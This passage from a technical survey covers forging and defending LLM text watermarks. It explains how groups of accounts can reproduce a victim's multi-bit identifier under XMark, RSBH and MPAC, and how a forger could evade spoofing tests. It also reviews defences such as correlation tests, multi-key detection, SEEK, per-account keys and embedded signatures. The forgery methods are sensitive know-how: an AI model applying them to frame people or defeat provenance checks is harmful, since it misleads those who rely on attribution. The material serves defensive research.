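Yoo and colleagues describe another design that feeds the message into the hash function along with the context. The lists for 0000 are then no more similar to those for 0001 than to those for 1111, so a forger would learn nothing about one account from another. But the decoder must try every possible message, which Yoo and colleagues consider too slow at 32 bits or more. MPAC and Cycle-Shift decode faster because the lists for different messages are related, and the forger uses the same relation.

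### XMark and RSBH

*XMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme meant to make identifiers readable in shorter texts. The scheme cuts the message into two-bit blocks, each with one of four possible values. The two preceding tokens determine which block is used. The software uses the key to shuffle the vocabulary in two different ways and cuts each shuffled version into quarters, one for each value. It then boosts every token that is outside the quarter for the block's value in both versions, which is 9/16 of the vocabulary on average. The decoder counts how many tokens fall in each quarter and picks the value with the fewest.

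Each token can provide evidence twice, so XMark's decoder gets more evidence from a short text. With 8-bit messages and 150 tokens, Xu and colleagues read 98.75% of the bits correctly, compared with 94% for MPAC. They tested XMark against paraphrasing and mixing with other text, but not against forgery.

Anyone can work out which block a token belongs to, because the choice doesn't depend on the key. For each block, the forger therefore needs only one account that has the victim's value there, and different blocks can use different accounts. Knowing the lists for the other three values also works, since the forger can then write tokens that count only towards those. With n random accounts, the forger has neither for a given block with probability (3 · 2ⁿ − 3)/4ⁿ. By this calculation, which follows from the reachability rule of Batorski and colleagues, a forger has a 95% chance of covering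 every block with eight accounts for an 8-bit message, ten for 32 bits and 11 for 64 bits.

RSBH is harder to forge because its green lists depend on the value of a whole segment, and the lists for different values are unrelated. In the tests with 8-bit messages, each segment had 16 possible values. To reproduce one of the victim's segments, the forger needs an account with the same value in the same place. A group of 32 random accounts includes at least one such account 87% of the time.

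RSBH's error correction helps the forger. Each 8-bit message became four segments, and the decoder could repair one wrong segment, so the forger had to get only three right. With 32 random accounts, the forger should be able to do this for about 92% of victims, and the measured success rate was 90%. For 16-bit messages, the forger needed 64 accounts.

The table averages the results for 8-bit messages across the four models. The rise in perplexity is a rough measure of the damage to the prose.

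| Watermark | Accounts used | Exact matches | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle-Shift | 1 | 100% | 5.4 | 56.7 |
| MPAC | 8 | 100% | 5.1 | 27.3 |
| XMark | 16 | 100% | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| StealthInk | 16 | 100% | 4.3 | 28.1 |
| RSBH | 32 | 90% | 5.0 | 24.5 |

Except for Cycle-Shift, these are the largest groups of accounts in the tests, so fewer accounts might have been enough. In the StealthInk test, each account had a fixed message, so the messages left out the timestamps that StealthInk's designers proposed.

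RSBH is the hardest scheme to forge here, although it was the easiest to imitate in *StealthInk*'s experiment, where the forger only had to pass the test for presence. A forger can easily learn one RSBH account's preferences, but these reveal little about any other account's. The number of accounts the forger needs depends mainly on how many values a segment can take. Longer segments would therefore offer more protection, but the decoder has to try every value, and RSBH is already slow. In Xu and colleagues' comparison with 8-bit messages, RSBH took 8.45 seconds to decode and MPAC took 0.06 seconds.

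Some watermarks are designed to handle groups of cooperating accounts. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) assigns identifiers from a fingerprinting code, which lets the provider trace a text to at least one member of the group if the text contains enough marked blocks. Fingerprinting codes usually assume that the group can't produce a bit that none of its members has. That assumption fails under MPAC, as the forged 0s at positions 3 and 4 show. The 2024 scheme builds on an undetectable watermark, meaning nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model from the unmarked one, so the comparison with the base model should reveal nothing.

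### What the rewriting does to the text

The attack is weakest at preserving what a text says, which is usually what an accusation depends on. Two language models rated how closely the MPAC rewrites matched the content of the originals, where 5 means the same content, 3 means at least one fact has changed or disappeared, and 1 means different content. The rewrites averaged 2.3 to 3.2, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for paraphrases that were also barred from repeating four-token sequences but were made without regard to the watermark.

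Forging damaged specific details most, because the strict rule removes any name or number that isn't on the victim's list, and half the vocabulary is missing at every step. Ordinary paraphrases kept 72% to 85% of the numbers and 77% to 89% of the names, while the forged versions kept 5% to 13% of the numbers and 21% to 35% of the names. The published examples come from the better-rated rewrites, but even one of those turns an in-app purchase into "an on-the-floor, in-app store purchase".

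The researchers also tried lifting the restriction when the chat model was fairly sure of its next token and was copying a number, name or negation from the original. The rewrites then kept 60% to 71% of the numbers and 56% to 71% of the names. Because some of these tokens counted against the victim's identifier, exact matches with 16-bit messages fell to between 86% and 95%.

A forger can work around much of the remaining damage. They choose the original text, so they can leave out details that rewriting is likely to damage. For 8- and 16-bit MPAC, a rewrite took one to three seconds on one data-centre graphics processor, so they can produce hundreds, keep those with a certificate of 100% and pick the one that reads best. A short threat or insult would survive rewriting better than a detailed false report, but some bits may get no votes in a short text.

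### From simulated accounts to a real service

Batorski and colleagues simulated every account on their own computers and attacked no deployed service. Their simulated provider returns the probability of every token after applying the watermark. Commercial services that show probabilities at all usually list only the most likely tokens, so the main threat comes from insiders and from users of services that run an open model and report detailed probabilities.

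The researchers counted how many times the forger has to look up one account's probabilities for one context. A 200-token rewrite took an average of 174 lookups under MPAC with 16-bit messages, 845 under MPAC with 32-bit messages, and 6,520 under RSBH with 32-bit messages. They didn't measure how many queries a forger would need if they saw only the generated words. If 100 samples could replace each lookup, a 32-bit MPAC rewrite would take about 84,500 queries, and rare words would still be hard to classify. But the forger could reuse MPAC's lists for later texts, because they depend only on the preceding token.

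Learning the identifiers may be a greater obstacle, because a provider doesn't need to tell customers what message their text carries. A forger with one MPAC account can still reverse every bit without knowing the message, since this only requires avoiding the account's green lists. But the forger can't tell whom the resulting message will name, if it names anyone.

The attack also requires all accounts to share one key, as they do in the published versions of these five schemes. If each account had a separate key, the forger could not learn anything about the victim's green lists from their own.

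Finally, the success rates count how often the decoder returned the chosen identifier, with no prior test of whether the text was marked. This probably makes little difference for MPAC, because under the strict rule nearly all the votes in a forgery are on the winning side.

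## Exposing forged marks and making them harder to produce

A forged text that passes the detector can still contain traces of how it was forged. A provider can look for these traces, or change the watermark so that a forger learns less from each answer. A multi-bit watermark can also carry a digital signature, which nobody can compute for a new text without the provider's signing key.

### Looking for gaps in the forger's knowledge

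A forger who learns from samples knows the green lists for common wording much better than those for rare wording. The provider's software has the key, so it can compute every list. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) used this difference to build a statistical test that is applied to texts the detector has already accepted.

For each token t, the provider records two numbers. The first, x_t, is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. The second, y_t, measures how often the token and its context occur together in ordinary text. The provider can't see the forger's samples, so a large collection of web pages stands in for them. The test then calculates the correlation between the two series, where x̄ and ȳ are their averages:

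S = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_t − x̄)² · Σ (y_t − ȳ)² )

In a forgery, S tends to be positive because the green tokens cluster in common sequences. In genuine text, S is slightly negative because many common sequences have only one likely continuation, so the watermark has little influence on which token comes next.

The exact value for genuine text varies, so the provider needs a comparison. It gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and lets the model write a marked continuation of similar length. If the two texts have T and T′ tokens, the test statistic is

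Z = (S_suspect − S_fresh) / √(1/T + 1/T′)

Suppose both texts have 500 tokens, half of them in common sequences and half in rare ones:

| Text | Green tokens in common sequences | Green tokens in rare sequences | Total green | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect text | 130 of 250 | 95 of 250 | 225 | 0.141 |
| Fresh marked text | 108 of 250 | 117 of 250 | 225 | −0.036 |

With γ = 0.25, the detector gives both texts the same z-score, 10.3. But the new statistic is (0.141 + 0.036) / 0.063, or about 2.8, which a genuine text would reach less than 1% of the time. The same proportions in 2,000 tokens would give 5.6.

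The table shows how many forgeries the test caught when it wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine marked texts. The attacked model was Llama 2 7B, and the forgers used either the stealing attack or distillation from samples.

| Forging method | Context | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | One token | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Stealing | Two tokens | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
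| Stealing | Three tokens | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Distillation | One token | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation | Two tokens | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The three-token results come from a stronger watermark (δ = 4 instead of 2), so they don't show that a longer context makes forgeries easier to expose.

The test is weak on short texts. With 200-token answers to Dolly prompts, it detected only 3% to 25% of the forgeries, so a provider could rarely use it to disown a single social media post. The provider can join several texts from the same source into a longer one, but it first has to establish that they share a source.

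Honest editing didn't push the test's false alarm rate above the intended level, even when Gloaguen and colleagues replaced up to 20% of genuine marked texts with human writing and had a model paraphrase others. Because the test tolerates such edits, it also won't expose piggyback spoofing.

The test also works on some watermarks without green lists. Under Aaronson's rule, it caught about 90% of distilled forgeries at 500 tokens, although it wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine texts instead of the intended 1%. On the scheme with a fixed key sequence, it caught 65% of forgeries when a text could start at four places in the sequence and 30% when it could start at 256. The researchers left out Unigram because a forger can learn its single list completely, which leaves no gaps to find.

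### How a forger could hide the gaps

Collecting more text helps the forger only slightly. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave a distilled model nine times as much training data, they still caught 87% of its 1,000-token forgeries, down from 94%, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Most of the extra text repeats common wording, so the forger still knows much less about rare sequences than about common ones. Writing the forgery with the victim's own base model didn't reliably help.

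A forger would do better to query the model about each context as it comes up. The forger would then know rare lists as well as common ones, and the correlation should disappear. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that forgers who choose their queries this way could avoid the test. Targeted displacement already works like this, since the forger looks up each context in the rewrite.

Targeted displacement may leave a different trace, because under its strict rule almost every token supports the victim's identifier. If 75% of the tokens in genuine text fall in the favoured half, a 200-token text should have about 150 of them, with a standard deviation of 6. A count of 190 would be suspiciously high. The forger could avoid this by boosting the victim's tokens more gently, but more of the votes would then be wrong.

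### Rejecting text that matches several keys

A provider can also make the samples an attacker collects less useful. Jovanović and colleagues found that choosing one of four keys at random for each answer did little to stop their stealing attack. *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) combines random keys with a new detection rule. The detector tests the text with every key and treats it as genuine only if exactly one matches. If none match, the text is unmarked, and if two or more match, the detector reports a forgery.

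The forger doesn't know which key produced which answer, so the counts mix the effects of all the keys. The tokens that look most favoured are often green under more than one key. A forgery full of these tokens therefore scores well with several keys at once, which text from the genuine software almost never does.

Each additional key gives an unmarked text another chance to match by accident, so the provider has to make each test stricter. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% with r keys, the provider can allow each test a rate of at most 1 − 0.99^(1/r), which is about 0.25% for four keys.

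The researchers collected 10,000 answers from Mistral-7B under four green-list schemes with δ = 4. They forged harmful answers and counted a forgery as successful if the detector accepted it and a language model judged it harmful. With one key, 56% to 80% of the forgeries succeeded, depending on the scheme and the questions. With four keys, 15% to 26% succeeded. When the provider switched at random between the four schemes, each with its own key, 9% to 13% succeeded. The detector wrongly rejected at most 3% of genuine texts.

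Aremu and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee for a forger who can't tell the keys apart. If a text matches each key independently with probability α, it matches exactly one with probability

r · α · (1 − α)^(r−1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

With four keys, the bound is 42%, and it stays above 37% however many keys the provider adds. The researchers describe the limit as 1/r for r keys, or 25% for four, but their theorem doesn't prove that.

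The independence assumption is a more serious problem. A forger who could sort the answers into groups by key, and learn from only one group, would produce texts that match one key and no other. The forger wouldn't even need to know which key it was. In an experiment, the researchers gave the forger some answers labelled by key to train a sorting program:

| Labelled answers per key | Other answers sorted correctly | Successful forgeries |
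|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 6% |
| 500 | 77% | 59% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 65% |

A real forger would normally have no labels, which makes sorting harder, but the guarantee doesn't rule out sorting. The defence also does nothing against piggybacking, because an edited answer still matches the one key used to mark it.

### Making a long context less brittle

A long context makes a watermark harder for forgers to learn, but it also lets small edits erase the mark. SEEK, introduced in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, uses a six-token context in which several tokens can independently support detection.

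A hash function gives every token in the vocabulary a value from 1 to 6. The software splits the vocabulary into six blocks, each with two possible green lists. For block 1, it checks whether any of the six preceding tokens has the value 1. If so, it uses the block's main list; otherwise, it uses the default list. It does the same for the other blocks and combines the six chosen lists into one green list.

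Suppose the preceding tokens have the values 2, 5, 2, 1, 5 and 6. Blocks 1, 2, 5 and 6 use their main lists, and blocks 3 and 4 use their defaults. If someone replaces the first token with one whose value is 4, block 4 switches to its main list. Block 2 still uses its main list because another token has the value 2, and the other blocks don't change either. The next token therefore keeps its colour unless it belongs to block 4. If the green list were instead generated from a hash of all six tokens together, it would change completely.

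The researchers compared SEEK with SelfHash, the green-list scheme that takes the minimum of several hashes. They measured how often forgeries made with the stealing attack succeeded, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. They also measured how often the detector still recognised genuine texts after ChatGPT paraphrased them, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100. The ranges cover three sets of prompts for each test.

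| Watermark | Forgeries accepted | Paraphrased texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SelfHash, window of four | 85–95% | 59–74% |
| SelfHash, window of six | 10–31% | 50–60% |
| SEEK, window of six | 7–18% | 69–86% |

The paper reports that SEEK reduces forgery by 82% to 92% compared with the window of four, but most of that reduction comes from the longer window. SEEK's clearer advantage is that it resists forgery as well as a long window does while surviving paraphrase better.

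An attack designed for SEEK might do much better than the stealing attack in the tests. Six blocks with two lists each make only 12 partial lists, and a given hash value appears among six preceding tokens about 67% of the time. In the published design, the hash values and blocks don't depend on the key, so a forger who knew them could sort the collected text by whether the relevant value was present and have plenty of examples of every list. The tested attack doesn't do this. The researchers also tried distillation, which succeeded 9% to 16% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%, but their student model had only half a billion parameters.

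### Giving every account its own key

The attack by Batorski and colleagues works only if accounts share a key. A provider could instead compute a separate key for each account from a master key and the account number. Even text pooled from thousands of accounts would then be of little use to a forger, because the accounts' watermarks would have unrelated preferences.

In effect, every account gets its own zero-bit watermark, and the provider identifies the account by finding the key that matches. Bai (2025), in *Let Watermarks Speak*, considers using a separate key for each message too slow when messages are long. A provider needs to test only the keys in use, but that could still be a million tests for each suspicious text.

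Testing so many keys also increases the risk of a chance match. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% with a million keys, each test can wrongly accept only about 1 in 100 million unmarked texts. For a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, this raises the number of green tokens needed from about 65 to 87. If genuine marked texts average 90 green tokens, about 30% of them would fail. If someone has already named a suspect, the provider can avoid this by testing only that suspect's key.

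Separate keys don't protect an account if a forger can collect its text, as with a shop that runs a public chatbot. They also don't stop anyone from editing a marked text.

Withholding token probabilities is simpler, but it doesn't stop insiders. Batorski and colleagues also didn't test how well their attack works for someone who sees only the generated words.

The measurements for the other defences are also hard to compare because they use different models, data sets and budgets, a problem Li and colleagues note in attack studies. Aremu and colleagues gave the forger 10,000 answers, while the SEEK experiments used 30,000. *RLSpoofer* tested a forger that needs only 100 training pairs on six watermarks, but none of them used several keys or SEEK's design.

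### An identifier and a signature of the same length

The changes to keys and green lists are meant to stop a forger from learning which words to write. A digital signature can protect a text even if the forger knows how to embed any bits. The provider keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. The provider uses the signing key to compute a signature of a few hundred bits from a text, and anyone can use the verification key to check that the signature belongs to that text. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature for a new text, even after seeing many signed ones.

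Suppose two watermarks each carry 328 bits. In the first, the bits are an account identifier, which is the same in every answer. A forger who has learned that account's preferences can write a new text with the same bits, and the decoder will return an exact match. In the second, the bits are a signature on the text, so they won't match if the forger copies them into a different text.

A longer identifier is harder to match by chance, and harder to reproduce in full if the forged mark is weak. But even a long identifier doesn't authenticate the text, because nothing links it to the surrounding words. A provider that wants to identify a user securely could embed the account number and a signature covering both the number and the text. A zero-bit watermark can't carry an account number or a signature, since its detector returns only a yes or no.

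### Signing a block of text

In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues showed how to hide a signature in a model's output so that anyone can check the watermark. They wanted public checking partly because a provider has a conflict of interest when a court asks whether its model wrote something, so it shouldn't be the only one who can run the test. Publishing an ordinary watermark key would let everyone forge the mark, but publishing a verification key doesn't reveal the signing key.

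The software works in four steps:

1. The model writes a short block of text in the usual way.
2. The software hashes this block and signs the hash. It adds some error correction and scrambles the result so that the bits look random.
3. The model proposes the next block of text. A public hash function turns this block into one or two bits. If they match the next bits of the signature, the software keeps the block, and otherwise the model proposes another.
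4. The software repeats the third step until the text contains the whole signature.

This method of drawing and discarding is called rejection sampling. Suppose the next signature bit is 0 and the model proposes "rose quickly after", which hashes to 1. The software discards it. If the next proposal, "had risen by dawn", hashes to 0, the software keeps it. Finding a match takes two proposals on average with one bit per block, and four with two bits. Because the signature bits look random, the method favours no particular wording overall, provided the model has enough plausible continuations.

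The software can get stuck when the text allows little choice of words. After "Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "rex", and if that hashes to the wrong bit, the software could keep trying forever. Error correction lets it accept a limited number of wrong blocks and move on.

To check a text, the verifier hashes the blocks to recover the signature, then uses the public key to test it against the signed block. A verifier who doesn't know where the signature starts can try each possible position.

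In the experiments, the software embedded 328 bits, or 360 with error correction that could repair two errors. Blocks were 16 or 32 characters long, and the signed block and its signature together took up about 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo gave the marked texts about the same quality scores as ordinary output. But many chatbot answers are too short to hold even one signature.

Public verification is one reason the string has to be so long. If only the provider needed to check texts, it could use a short tag computed with a secret key. A forger who couldn't query the checker would have a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing a 32-bit tag. But outsiders would again have to trust the provider's answer.

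### What the signature protects

An ordinary false-positive rate covers only people who write without knowledge of the key. Fairoze and colleagues use a stronger standard, which assumes that the forger has the public key and any number of genuine marked texts. They call a watermark unforgeable if this forger has only a negligible chance of producing a text that the detector accepts and that shares no run of a certain length with the genuine texts.

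The length of that run matters because the proof guarantees only that a forgery must copy one signed block, which in the experiments could be as short as 16 characters, the length of "The company said". The forger can take this block and its signature from a genuine answer, then use another model to write a different continuation that carries the same signature bits. The hash function is public, so the forger can run the same rejection sampling as the provider. The result would pass verification without breaking the formal definition.

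Signing a much longer block would force the forger to copy more genuine text, but the watermark would take up even more space. The scheme as tested therefore proves only that the provider signed a short phrase, not that its model wrote the whole passage.

The watermark is also easy to destroy. Changing one character of the signed block changes its hash, so the signature no longer matches. The hash of each later block depends on all earlier blocks that carry the same signature, so an edit to one of these blocks also scrambles the remaining bits. Error correction may repair a change near the end, but not one near the beginning.

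A long text can contain several signatures, and detection requires only one intact copy. The researchers guarantee detection if the text keeps an unbroken stretch at least twice the combined length of a signed block and its signature. In their most compact setting, that stretch is about 2,000 tokens, so light editing throughout an essay would usually leave no copy intact.

### Detecting changes without losing the source

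With a signature alone, an edited text looks the same as one the model never wrote. *Bileve* (2024) combines the signature with a coarser signal that can still identify the source after the signature breaks. If a harmful text has a valid signature, someone probably got the model to write it by bypassing its safety rules. If it has only the coarser signal, someone may have altered a harmless answer. *Bileve* distinguishes five such cases.

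Gloaguen and colleagues note that this protection lowers text quality. *Bileve* suggests skipping tokens where the model has little choice and spreading each signature bit over several tokens, which would disturb the wording less but require more tokens.

Bai uses a chain of hashes instead of a signature. The software hashes the user's prompt and embeds the hash in the opening section of the answer. It then hashes that section and embeds the result in the next one, and so on. Each bit has its own stretch of text, which the decoder can read as 0, 1 or unmarked. The bits survive light editing, but the hash of an altered section no longer matches the bits in the section after it. A verifier can therefore see that the model wrote the text and roughly where someone changed it.

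Including the prompt prevents forgeries that need no editing. Someone could take a chatbot's genuine advice on searing a steak and present it as the answer to a question about a dead pet. The signature scheme by Fairoze and colleagues would still accept the answer because it signs only the output, but with Bai's chain, the first hash wouldn't match the false prompt.

The last section has nothing after it to hold its hash, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Bai considers a full signature too long for a single answer, because each embedded bit may need 100 bits of text or more. But a hash also takes a lot of space. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds about 16 bits, so at 100 bits of text per embedded bit, a 128-bit hash would need roughly 800 tokens, and protecting those would take another 800.

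A hash also gives weaker protection than a signature, because anyone can compute it. The proof shows that a forger can't alter protected text and keep the old hash valid. It doesn't cover a forger who learns to embed bits and adds a new, correct hash. In the published algorithms, every bit appears to restart the same sequence of random numbers. Gu and colleagues' student models learned another watermark with a fixed sequence, so this one may be learnable too.

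### Signatures that tolerate small changes

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) attributes the brittleness of these schemes to the signature, which any change to the signed block invalidates. It calls for a signature that remains valid after small changes and conjectures that one is possible. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) constructed one in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*.

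Lin and colleagues first had to change what counts as a forgery. Under the usual definition, a signature is forged if it verifies for any text that the provider didn't sign, even if only a comma differs. Any watermark that survives editing would therefore count as forgeable. They instead require the verifier to accept a text if it closely resembles part of a genuine output, and to reject it otherwise. A forger succeeds only if the verifier accepts a text that is very different from everything the model gave the forger.

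One construction uses property-preserving hashes, which are short summaries that reveal whether two texts are close without containing either text in full. The provider signs the summary of a passage and hides the signed summary in the model's output. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the summary with the text it is examining.

This definition still allows piggybacking, since changing "eight" medals to "three" leaves the text very close to the original. A second feature, recoverability, lets the verifier reconstruct nearly all of the original passage, so anyone can see that the model wrote "eight". A person can then compare the two versions and decide whether the edit changed the meaning, whereas meaning-based watermarks need an automatic test for this.

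The proof covers replaced text but not insertions or deletions. The construction is also theoretical, so it doesn't establish how long an ordinary answer must be to carry such a signature.
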